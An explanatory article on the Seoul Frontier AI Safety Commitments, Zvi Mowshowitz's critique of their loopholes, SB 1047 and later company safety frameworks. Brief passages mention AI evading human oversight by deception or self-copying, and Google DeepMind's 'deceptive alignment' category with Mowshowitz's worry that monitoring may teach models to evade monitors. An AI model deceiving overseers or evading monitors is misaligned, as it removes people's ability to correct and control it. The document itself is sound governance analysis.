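# Zvi Mowshowitz on the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and their loopholes

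## What did the companies promise in Seoul?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises by AI companies to test their most advanced models for severe risks and to publish their policies for handling what they find. The governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, with sixteen companies as signatories. The summit was the second in a series of international meetings on AI, after Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and before Paris in February 2025. The text contains eight numbered promises, and most of the argument about them concerns their wording.

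Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer and former competitive player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, has argued about that wording at more length than most. He publishes a long AI update every week in his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, and now considers himself a journalist. He wrote in *RTFB* (2024) that "there is no substitute for reading the bill," so when a bill or a company policy comes out, he tends to comment on it clause by clause.

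### Safety frameworks before Seoul

The main document each signatory promised to produce is a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers' frameworks, uses the term for a policy on how a company identifies, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The companies have their own names for these policies, but the idea is usually that if tests show a model has some dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place before it goes any further.

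Three of the companies had a framework before they came to Seoul. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy concerns large-scale devastation that a model directly causes, either because someone misuses it (a terrorist group building a bioweapon, say) or because the model acts on its own against its designers' intent. In May 2024 Anthropic summed up the policy as five commitments, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *AI #65* (2024), and they show how such a framework is meant to run:

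1. Anthropic names "red line capabilities", abilities that would make a model too dangerous to store or release under its current security.
2. It tests its models for them, and if it cannot show that a red line capability is absent, it acts as though the capability were present.
3. It builds a stricter standard of safety and security for models that have crossed a red line, and pauses training or deployment if that standard is not ready.
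4. Before it starts work that needs the stricter standard, it publishes the next set of red lines.
5. It sets up checks on itself, including oversight by its board and stress tests of its own evaluations.

OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind was the last of the three, announcing its policy in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul text. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company had set "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, and would discuss them in Seoul the following week. In *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, Mowshowitz pointed out that DeepMind and OpenAI rate each capability separately, whereas Anthropic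 bases its safety levels on a broader view of the model. He would have liked some standardization.

Safety frameworks existed before the Seoul commitments, but the number of companies promising to adopt them was new. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that the commitments amount to what Anthropic calls Responsible Scaling Policies, and that getting companies to adopt such policies had been a key goal of some AI safety advocates. Most of the sixteen companies had no framework at the time, as the governance researcher Markus Anderljung observed when the text came out.

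### The eight promises

The official text, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), applies only to "frontier AI", meaning very capable general-purpose AI that can handle many kinds of task and whose abilities "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models." This definition is relative to the best models of the day and includes no fixed measure, such as an amount of computing power. A signatory whose models trail well behind the leaders could therefore argue that it has no frontier model and nothing to assess.

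The eight promises fall under three "outcomes": companies manage risks effectively (items I to V), they are accountable (item VI), and they are appropriately transparent to outsiders (items VII and VIII). Each item opens with something the companies "will" do. Much of the detail comes in weaker sentences that use "should", and the phrase "as appropriate" appears repeatedly.

Under Item I, a company will assess the risks of its frontier models across their whole lifecycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, the context in which the company develops and deploys it, and how well the company's mitigations (measures that lower a risk) work. Companies should also consider, as appropriate, the results of evaluations by independent testers and by their home governments, meaning the governments of the countries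 where they have their headquarters. For the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, that is the Chinese government. The qualifier on training matters because a company's own staff, or a thief, can misuse a finished model before the public has access to it.

Item II introduces thresholds, and the rest of the text depends on them. A threshold is the point at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Each company sets its own thresholds, then has to check whether a model has crossed one and monitor how close its models are to doing so. Companies should take input from "trusted actors", including home governments as appropriate, and keep their thresholds in line with any relevant international agreements those governments have joined. They should also explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an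 intolerable risk.

A footnote lets companies define a threshold by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the context of deployment, or other relevant factors. A capability threshold might be that a model gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, and a laboratory can design a test for that. A risk threshold would need an estimate of how likely it is that someone actually builds and uses the weapon, which depends on a great deal besides the model. The footnote adds one condition: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

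The next day, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* (2024), 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, with proposals to discuss before the Paris summit. They gave two examples of AI abilities that could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deception or self-copying. China took part in the discussions but is not listed as a signatory. The agreement did not change the companies' commitments, which let them set their own thresholds.

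Under item III, companies promise to explain how they will identify and implement mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds. The text's two examples are modifying a system's behaviour, such as by training a model to refuse certain requests, and "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it.

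Item IV drew the most attention. In it, the companies promise to set out explicit processes they will follow if a model's risks meet or exceed a threshold. These include processes to continue development and deployment "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds," where residual risks are those that remain after mitigation. The item ends with the document's strongest commitment, which is not to develop or deploy a model at all, "in the extreme", if mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

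Suppose a company finds that its new model gives real help with a biological weapon, and that this crosses its threshold. The company can add mitigations, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions and tighter security around the weights, and then assess the risk again. If it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold, it may proceed. It has to halt only if no available mitigation would reduce the risk enough, and the company makes that judgment too. But the promise covers development as well as release. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, claimed less for it at the end of the summit, when she spoke of thresholds beyond which companies "won't release their models."

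The remaining items are mostly about maintaining the first four and making them visible to others. In item V the companies promise to keep investing in their ability to carry out items I to IV, and to contribute to and take into account emerging best practice and international standards. Item VI commits them to adhere to items I to V. In practice this means internal governance, with each company assigning roles and responsibilities, providing sufficient resources, and keeping its arrangements under review.

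In Item VII, the companies promise public transparency about all of this, except where disclosure would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal ..." They should still share the withheld information with trusted actors, such as their home governments, as appropriate. Item VIII requires each company to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing its models' risks, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to that framework. Because of the words "if at all," a company that involves no outsiders can keep this promise by saying so.

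Before the numbered items, the companies also say they will implement current best practices, including internal and external red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses), cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights, incentives for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and ways for users to tell whether audio or images come from an AI. Another passage there allows a company's approach to "evolve in the future", given the state of the science, as long as the company announces the changes publicly and explains its reasons.

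Companies have often used that latitude. *Published company policies*, an index maintained by the model-testing non-profit METR, shows Anthropic's policy going from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) added a new kind of capability level to its framework in April 2026. Revising a framework is not in itself a breach, and one that stayed the same while models improved would soon be useless, but a company can also use revisions to lower its standards.

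### Who signed, and what binds them

Sixteen companies originally signed the commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) named them, and TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) listed them with their home countries. The UK government added further organisations to its page for the commitments on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the same day that four had joined.

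| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | Added in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic AI, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.ai, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

The signatories vary widely. Nvidia mainly designs the chips that others use to train their models, while Magic AI is a Californian start-up that says it is building artificial general intelligence. Some signatories keep their model weights private, and others let anyone download them.

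The companies promised to publish their safety frameworks by "the upcoming AI Summit in France", the AI Action Summit that opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The original signatories had almost nine months to do this, while the four newcomers joined three days before the deadline.

The text describes the companies' promises as "voluntary commitments". There is no penalty for a company that misses the deadline or breaks a promise, and no body has the power to decide whether one has done so. Several people who welcomed the commitments assumed that law would have to follow. In the British government's announcement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that they helped to lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

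There was already some reason to doubt that voluntary commitments would be enough. At Bletchley Park, four major developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit: 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. When the magazine asked the responsible ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

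In *AI #65*, in May 2024, Mowshowitz listed the summit among eight topics he had no time for, remarked that it had been "remarkably quiet all around", and correctly guessed that it would be one of the two that never got their own post. He covered the Seoul commitments in June in one section of a weekly update, *AI #70* (2024), where he reprinted all eight items and the definitions. His list of signatories has only fifteen names because Google is missing. He wrote that the text "seems like an excellent start?".

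## What did Mowshowitz find missing in the text?

Mowshowitz began the passage, headed "You've Got Seoul", by saying that the summit was mostly diplomacy. That made it hard for him to tell whether anything had changed, since in diplomacy "nothing is done until everything is done." He thought the companies' commitments went further. Below the reprinted text, he called it "remarkably similar to SB 1047" and listed what was missing compared with that bill.

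SB 1047 was a California bill, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, that would have put legal safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. The legislature passed it in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. In June, when Mowshowitz was writing, it was still in committee. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis dated 18 June, describes roughly the version he would have seen. The duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, about ten times the computing power used for the best models of the day, at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests. Before using or releasing it, the developer had to check whether it could cause a "critical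 harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not use or release the model if that risk was unreasonable.

Most of that has a counterpart in the Seoul commitments. Mowshowitz wrote that the "only substantial parts missing" were the shutdown protocol and the protection of model weights until a company intentionally releases them. He added that companies, rather than governments, set the thresholds. He did not call any of the three a loophole.

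### Shutdown and model weights

In item IV the companies promise to stop, but not to keep the ability to stop. If a company has sold access to a model through several cloud providers, to customers who have built it into their own products, it could decide that the risk is too high and then find that withdrawing the model takes weeks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that passed in August, would have required a developer to have the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training began. The developer would also have had to describe in detail when it would use that capability, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. A signatory could put all this into its safety framework, but none of the eight items requires it.

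So Mowshowitz was right about shutdown, though the difference is smaller than it sounds. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, told Representative Zoe Lofgren, a critic of the bill, that the shutdown duty covered only models in the developer's possession. A company that had published a model's weights would no longer have been responsible for shutting that model down.

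He was less right about the weights. Item III gives security for unreleased weights as an example of a mitigation. In the preamble to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' text, the companies also promise to invest in that security, including safeguards against insiders. Mowshowitz's reprint omits the preamble, which may be why he missed that promise.

The commitments lack a standard of security. A company can keep a promise to invest in security by spending almost any amount. And because item III concerns keeping risks within thresholds, a company that thinks its models are nowhere near one can argue that it doesn't need strong security yet. From the start of training, SB 1047 would have required protection suited to the risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats" (skilled and well-funded attackers, such as state hacking groups).

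Mowshowitz had reason to care about this, because in the same newsletter he summarised at length a report on model theft by the research organisation RAND. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights and proposes five security levels, each defined by the strength of attacker it should withstand. He wrote that an attack at the highest level would almost certainly succeed against any major laboratory, and that this was fine for now but would not stay fine. An outsider could check a promise to reach a particular level much more easily than a promise to invest.

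### Who should set the thresholds

Mowshowitz thought that company-set thresholds seemed "worse for everyone", including the companies. He reasoned that a government standard offers safe harbour, which protects a company that meets the standard if someone later complains that it should have done more. Without a government standard, he wrote, companies are exposed to "arbitrary declarations later".

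Suppose a company sets a threshold in good faith and stays below it, but a criminal still uses its model to attack a hospital network. The company then has to defend its choice of threshold as well as its conduct, perhaps to a regulator who decided what the right threshold was only after the attack. If the government had set the threshold, the company could point out that it had complied.

This argument works only if there is some liability to be protected from. The Seoul commitments create none, so a company that expects no law to follow loses little by choosing its own thresholds and can set them high. SB 1047 would not have fully protected developers from liability either. The California Legislature defined the harms and the amount of computing power, but developers would have written their own protocols and tests. Under the bill's final version, the quality of a developer's protocol and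 how faithfully the developer followed it would have been "relevant but not conclusive" to whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

An earlier draft had come closer, with a "limited duty exemption" for developers who could give reasonable assurance that a model had no hazardous capability. In *AI #69* (2024), a week before his Seoul write-up, Mowshowitz complained that he was one of about five people who understood the exemption as an opportunity for companies rather than a requirement, and that the Chamber of Commerce had fought hard to kill it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the chamber's objection that developers had to make the judgement before training a model, when they had nothing to test.

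The think tank ICFG had urged the countries going to Seoul to prohibit the open release of any model trained with 10^25 operations or more. Mowshowitz contrasted this with SB 1047, which had a threshold ten times higher and required only reasonable assurance of safety.

Markus Anderljung, whom Mowshowitz quoted in the same passage, was less worried about companies setting the first thresholds. They would have to publish them, which would let others spot any that were not sensible, and he expected governments and others to have more say in time. Publication should help critics catch a plainly absurd threshold, but one that is merely loose is harder to catch because they need some idea of where it ought to be. Critics also need test results to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and item VII gives companies grounds for withholding those results.

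### The argument from SB 1047

Mowshowitz used the similarity between the commitments and the bill to argue against the bill's opponents. He thought a signatory would have to detail its safety protocols, which would reveal in broad terms what it was training. It would also need procedures to verify its mitigations, and would have to comply with shifting international standards that nobody had defined in advance. "So if this is so terrible, presumably companies would not sign… oh," he wrote, and then listed the companies that had signed.

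Mowshowitz had also quoted Dan Hendrycks, who pointed out on 7 June that the major developers had already committed to testing their models and even to stopping development if the risk became catastrophic. Hendrycks found it "revealing how many people oppose regulation" that would make companies keep some of these promises. He directs the Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund was one of the bill's three sponsors, so he was not neutral.

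Mowshowitz's summary makes the commitments sound stricter than they are. In item V the companies agree only to "take into account" emerging standards, not to comply with them. But the commitments do overlap with the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement." When Lofgren objected that the standards behind the bill did not yet exist, Wiener cited the Seoul commitments in reply.

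Some of the signatories did campaign against SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) named Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that mobilized against the bill, objecting that it regulated how developers build models rather than the harm people do with them. In the UK government's announcement of the Seoul commitments in May, OpenAI's Anna Makanju had praised them as an important step. By August, OpenAI was warning in a letter against the bill that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. According to Fortune (2024), it wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead.

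Still, the companies had not promised everything that opponents of SB 1047 called impossible. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, objected in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that developers would have to certify their models against harm by any user of any app built on them, "an impossible task" that could end in a perjury charge. The Seoul commitments involve no such certification. Brookings, an American think tank, counted claims about perjury among the most significant misrepresentations of the bill, so this fear of legal exposure may have been overblown, but Hendrycks's remark does not address it.

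The same safety practices can cost a company much more when the law requires them than when the company promises them voluntarily. Under the California Legislature's final version of the bill, the Attorney General could have sued over violations that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million, before any damages. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A company could intend to test its models and still not want a California court to decide, after an accident, whether its tests had been good enough.

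Seb Krier of Google DeepMind gave a different reason for caution, which Mowshowitz reprinted in the same newsletter as a good case for not regulating too fast. Krier argued that early laws force governments to fix precise rules for evaluations and mitigations while both are still changing. He preferred to observe first, then develop standards, and legislate only if necessary. Mowshowitz agreed that bad rules are hard to reverse, but he thought SB 1047 was mainly about transparency and monitoring, and so was compatible with Krier's approach.

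A signatory could therefore oppose the bill without hypocrisy. But if its promise is easier to make because nobody can enforce it, it is also less valuable to everyone else. Wiener made much the same point when he wrote that the public should not have to rely on "voluntary, unenforceable industry commitments".

### What the wording allows

Several phrases in the commitments give companies a lot of discretion, though Mowshowitz did not examine individual phrases in *AI #70*. "As appropriate" occurs four times in the eight items, and the company decides what is appropriate because nobody else is assigned to. The phrase is not a flaw in itself. SB 1047 also used it, for instance in the duty to consider the side effects of a shutdown, but under that bill a court could have overruled the developer.

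The words "only if they assess" in item IV probably matter more. They make the promise depend on what the company believes about the remaining risk, so a careless assessment that comes out favourably satisfies it as well as a careful one. Someone has to make the assessment, and the developer usually knows the model best. But under Senator Wiener's SB 1047, a developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whatever its own assessment. The early June version of the bill was similarly soft, because it directed developers to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that this arguably required them only to try their best, and its amendments replaced the wording with a prohibition.

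The exception for commercial information in item VII has a company weigh the damage to its own business against the benefit to society, which is hard to do impartially. SB 1047 also let developers redact trade secrets, but the Attorney General could ask for the full document. Stein-Perlman (2024) pointed out the weakness of "if at all" in item VIII on the day of the announcement, in the forum post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*.

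The text was loose because sixteen companies from six countries had to accept it, and because publishing some test results would help someone who wanted to build a weapon. In the UK government's announcement, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield praised the commitments for "offering flexibility" as AI changes, but a company that doesn't want to restrain itself can also use that flexibility.

A company that wanted to carry on as before could still sign the commitments and publish a framework. For item II, it could declare that a model would pose an intolerable risk if it enabled an untrained person to carry out every step of a biological attack that kills ten thousand people. It could explain that its own experts chose this threshold, give an engineered pandemic as an example, and brief an official in its home government. This would meet the requirements of item II, because the threshold is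 specific and, in principle, testable. But a model could help a trained biologist through most of the steps of making a weapon and still fall below the threshold.

Item IV then has little effect, because its processes begin only when a model reaches a threshold. Suppose a later model does reach one. The company trains the model to refuse questions about pathogens and has its own staff repeat the tests. The model refuses nearly every time, so the company assesses the residual risk as below the threshold and releases the model. If a student finds a way around the refusals a week later, the assessment was wrong, but the company has still kept its promise.

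For item VII, the company publishes its framework and a statement that all its models are below the threshold. It withholds the test questions because they could help an attacker, and the scores because competitors could learn from them. Both reasons are respectable, but nobody outside the company can check the statement without the questions and scores. The company tells its government that more detail is available on request, but the government does not request any.

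This company would still break the commitments if it published no threshold, chose one that nobody could assess, or released a model that it had itself judged too dangerous. Critics could also read the threshold and attack it, as they later did with Meta's.

On the first day, Stein-Perlman compared the commitments with what the companies were already doing. Part of him thought this was the best possible commitment short of every company adopting one specific policy. Of the three companies that already had frameworks, only Anthropic had largely turned a threshold into concrete tests. He added that a comparison like his does not capture where the thresholds are or whether the mitigations are sufficient, which he considered crucial but hard to write commitments about. He also warned that a company might publish a basically meaningless policy without anyone noticing, since people paid almost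 no attention to what the existing policies said.

Mowshowitz also complained, though not in his list, that the text does not deal with how companies use their models internally. He thought much of the risk might come from a laboratory using AI to develop more AI. SB 1047 would have covered some of this, because its duties applied before a developer used a model for anything beyond training and evaluation. The Seoul signatories promised to be careful when they "develop" and "deploy" their models, but the text does not define "deploy" in a way that settles whether a company's own use counts.

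## Did the companies publish adequate frameworks by the Paris summit?

Ten of the sixteen original signatories had a safety framework around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, if xAI's draft counts. Mowshowitz reviewed five of the frameworks that month, starting with Meta's and Google DeepMind's in the days before the summit. He wrote that "no one has what I would consider a sufficient framework yet," though he thought OpenAI and Anthropic were further along than the others.

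### Who published

Six months after the Seoul summit, METR counted three detailed frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (November 2024), from the same three companies that had one before the summit. A footnote mentioned a policy from Magic, which had not yet signed the commitments. In the March 2025 edition, METR counted twelve.

Ten of those came from original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two came from later signatories, Magic and Nvidia. OpenAI met the deadline with its beta version from December 2023, which predated the commitments. xAI's framework had the word "DRAFT" on every page. METR's copy of that draft is dated 20 February, ten days late, but some version was out early enough for Mowshowitz to review it in the week of the summit.

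METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories as having no framework. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI signed in Seoul, while 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. IBM and Samsung are harder to classify, because IBM summarised its existing governance practices without addressing severe risks and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories broke the promise, which matches METR's six plus IBM and Samsung. In December 2025, METR still listed the same twelve companies as having published frameworks.

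Mowshowitz was more generous, writing in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* (2025) that "all major Western labs" had now issued frameworks. He named the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which never signed the commitments, as an exception. His claim is true only if Mistral is not a major lab, and he wrote in the same post that Mistral was increasingly clearly not a serious player. But Mistral had signed the commitments, and by his account President Macron promoted it endlessly at the summit.

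The Paris summit's programme included no follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks in Seoul, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The physicist Max Tegmark, in Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, said the summit should have turned the voluntary commitments into requirements to test new systems and share the results. Mowshowitz read a leaked copy of the closing statement and found nothing in it about safeguards, frameworks or earlier commitments. He expected the frameworks to be the "concrete legacy" of the series of summits.

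Some of the published frameworks lacked things the companies had promised. METR checked twelve frameworks for common elements, two of which, capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, correspond closely to items II and IV of the Seoul text. Nine had capability thresholds. Those from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not, which is not necessarily a breach, since the text lets companies define thresholds in other ways. Only seven set conditions for halting development. Four of the ten original signatories that published (Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI) set no such conditions and so left out the strongest commitment in the Seoul text.

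### Meta and Google DeepMind

Meta, one of the seven, promised to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and mitigation was impossible. Mowshowitz gave Meta credit for this and said that having any policy was better than having none, but he disliked almost everything else about the document and summed it up as "lol, we're Meta". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) reported a review panel's finding that Meta and three other developers had since weakened or dropped such promises to stop development.

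Mowshowitz mainly objected to how Meta decides which risks count. Meta defines its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a list of threat scenarios, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. If another company's model could already do the same, Meta does not count the risk. But Meta usually releases its model weights. A company that keeps its weights private can block an abusive customer or fix a weakness the next day, whereas Meta cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Mowshowitz feared that Meta would cite a danger in a competitor's closed model to justify releasing an open model with the same danger.

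Meta also wanted to confirm that attackers could carry out a threat in practice, given the obstacles they face. Mowshowitz replied that the obstacles might later disappear while the model would still be available. He was pleasantly surprised that Meta planned to test models in the form it would release, but Meta meant to consider only the tools that existed at the time.

He also found it inconsistent that Meta's "high" risk level, one below critical, applies when a model gives significant help towards a threat scenario, with no mention of uniqueness. He thought this standard was reasonable if Meta meant it. He considered the cyber scenarios a good-faith effort and the chemical and biological ones workable. The framework left out nuclear and radiological weapons, persuasion, and AI that speeds up AI research.

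Meta's framework has no section on governance, which leaves open who could hold the company to it. Meta can also add or remove catastrophic outcomes from its list without following any fixed procedure. Adding outcomes is desirable, since nobody can foresee every risk, but Mowshowitz argued that a company that wants to bind itself makes its rules difficult to loosen, and Meta had not done so.

He liked Google DeepMind's version 2.0 much better. Google had matched its capability levels to specific mitigations, which version 1.0 had not done, and had named the internal council that would review the framework's implementation. It also intended to tell government authorities when a model reached a dangerous level. He most welcomed a new category, deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. Google's first defence against this was automated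 monitoring. Mowshowitz thought that would work only briefly and might teach a model to evade the monitor. Google admitted it had no answer yet for more capable models. He accepted this as long as Google would halt if it reached that point without one.

Google also took some steps back. Version 1.0 had tied testing to a sixfold increase in computing power or three months of progress, and Google replaced this with a more flexible rule. Mowshowitz conceded that a fixed interval will sometimes be foolish, but at current levels of trust he wanted hard commitments. Naver had put almost the same interval into its own framework, so this was not an outlandish request. He also suspected that Google had raised several of its danger thresholds. For security, Google used the five levels from the RAND report on model theft. Mowshowitz wanted at least level three for any model that reached a critical capability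 level, and thought even level four was inadequate for a model that could do AI research by itself.

### Amazon, Microsoft and xAI

Mowshowitz called Amazon's framework strong on security and otherwise a stripped-down version of Google's. As an example of its vagueness, he quoted the passage on automated AI research. Amazon worries there that such research could speed up work on weapons and cyberattacks, the other two dangers on its list. He thought this missed the larger danger, that AI systems which improve themselves could become far more capable than people. He was forgiving because Amazon was not training frontier models, and he liked that it would test for dangers during training.

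Microsoft surprised Mowshowitz. Its framework applies to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, and to any model that does well on a list of general benchmarks or that Microsoft expects to be at the frontier. When testing, Microsoft tries to draw out a model's full abilities and allows for the resources that attackers will have later, which he had found missing at Meta. Its high-risk level for autonomy covers a model that can do several days' worth of general human work by itself, or most coding tasks as well as an expert. Microsoft will not deploy a model at that level without further mitigation, and Mowshowitz called the definition "pretty damn good". But he read the governance section as essentially putting executives in charge, and he saw no practical barrier to management going around the framework.

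xAI had named the five benchmarks it would use to look for dangerous knowledge and skills, and he praised it for committing to particular tests. The draft gave current scores for comparison, but not the scores that would trigger mitigations. He worried that the tests were too easy and that models were already close to the maximum. A benchmark like this is a fixed set of questions, so a model can do badly on it and still be dangerous in a way the questions do not cover. For that reason he wanted xAI to use red-teaming and broader evaluations too. xAI admitted that its plans for loss of control were unfinished, and he preferred that to a pretence of knowing.

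Mowshowitz may have been too hard on xAI about red-teaming. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, reports that the February draft committed xAI to external red-teaming of its safeguards and contained specific thresholds. Either Mowshowitz overlooked these passages or xAI added them between his review and 20 February.

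Even so, he thought that Amazon and Microsoft took the exercise seriously and that xAI was trying. He compared Meta to a child whose mother is forcing it to apologise.

### Do the disclaimers break the promise?

Tyler Johnston, director of the American watchdog group the Midas Project, raised a different problem in a comment on Mowshowitz's post about Meta and Google. He found a disclaimer in each framework. Meta promises to protect its critical-risk models against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google writes that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

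Johnston asked, with some sarcasm, whether he had missed the part of the Seoul commitments that lets companies abandon their promises when others do worse or when keeping them is bad for business. The text published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments contains no such exception. The promise to halt depends on whether mitigations can keep the risk below the threshold, regardless of cost or what rivals do. Commercial interest appears in item VII, but only as a reason to withhold information. Johnston wondered whether a policy with such an exception could count as fulfilling the commitment, or whether the companies should label it a statement of intentions.

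Mowshowitz had praised the same passage from Google. Google argues that some mitigations lose much of their value to society unless every leading developer adopts them. If three companies have equally capable models and one has poor security, a thief will target that one, and the money the other two spent on security will have achieved little. Mowshowitz called the situation something of a stag hunt. In this example from game theory, hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, and each would rather share a stag than catch a hare alone. Nobody gains by cheating as long as the others cooperate, so each hunter needs assurance that the others will take part. On this reading, Google is telling its rivals that it will adopt the mitigations if they do too.

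Both men have a point, but Johnston's reading of the Seoul text is better. Google had promised to keep risks below its thresholds, regardless of what anyone else did. Google's argument also fits some risks better than others. If one of its models escaped its control, a competitor's carelessness would not make the harm any smaller. And a conditional offer reassures others only if they know what would satisfy the condition, and Google does not define "similar protocols".

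Meta's disclaimer is harder to defend because it has nothing to do with coordination. No company can promise perfect security, but the Seoul text covers that case by committing companies to stop if adequate mitigation is impossible.

The SaferAI researchers found that Anthropic, like Google, had made its safeguards depend partly on its competitors. Anthropic had reserved the right to lower them if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. The researchers warn that such standards can fall together, because each company that relaxes its own lowers the baseline for the others. They also include a reply from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

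### Grades and scores

On the first official day of the summit, Johnston published the Seoul Commitment Tracker, which graded the sixteen original signatories. The Midas Project (2025) announced the results on 19 February. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, reports that by the tracker's count six companies fully met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short. Meta and xAI were among the companies that had not fully met them.

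Mowshowitz complained that the tracker's grades were bunched too closely and that it was "far too generous to Meta". They do look bunched. Six original signatories had no proper framework, and if those were the six with an F, all ten companies that published got between a B- and a D. Johnston also criticized the frameworks, writing that the companies differed mostly in how vague they could be while claiming to manage risks. He told readers not to take the grades too seriously.

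The SaferAI researchers scored all twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them and setting limits, mitigating them, and governance. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

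| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |

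Much of this agrees with Mowshowitz. Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead, as he had said. Amazon has the best score of the twelve for securing its models, 74%, but does poorly at identifying risks. Meta is below the median on governance. The researchers rated Microsoft more favorably than he did. They gave it the highest marks for naming who is responsible for risks and for internal audit, though they could not tell whether the auditors would examine the risks or only check that staff had followed procedure.

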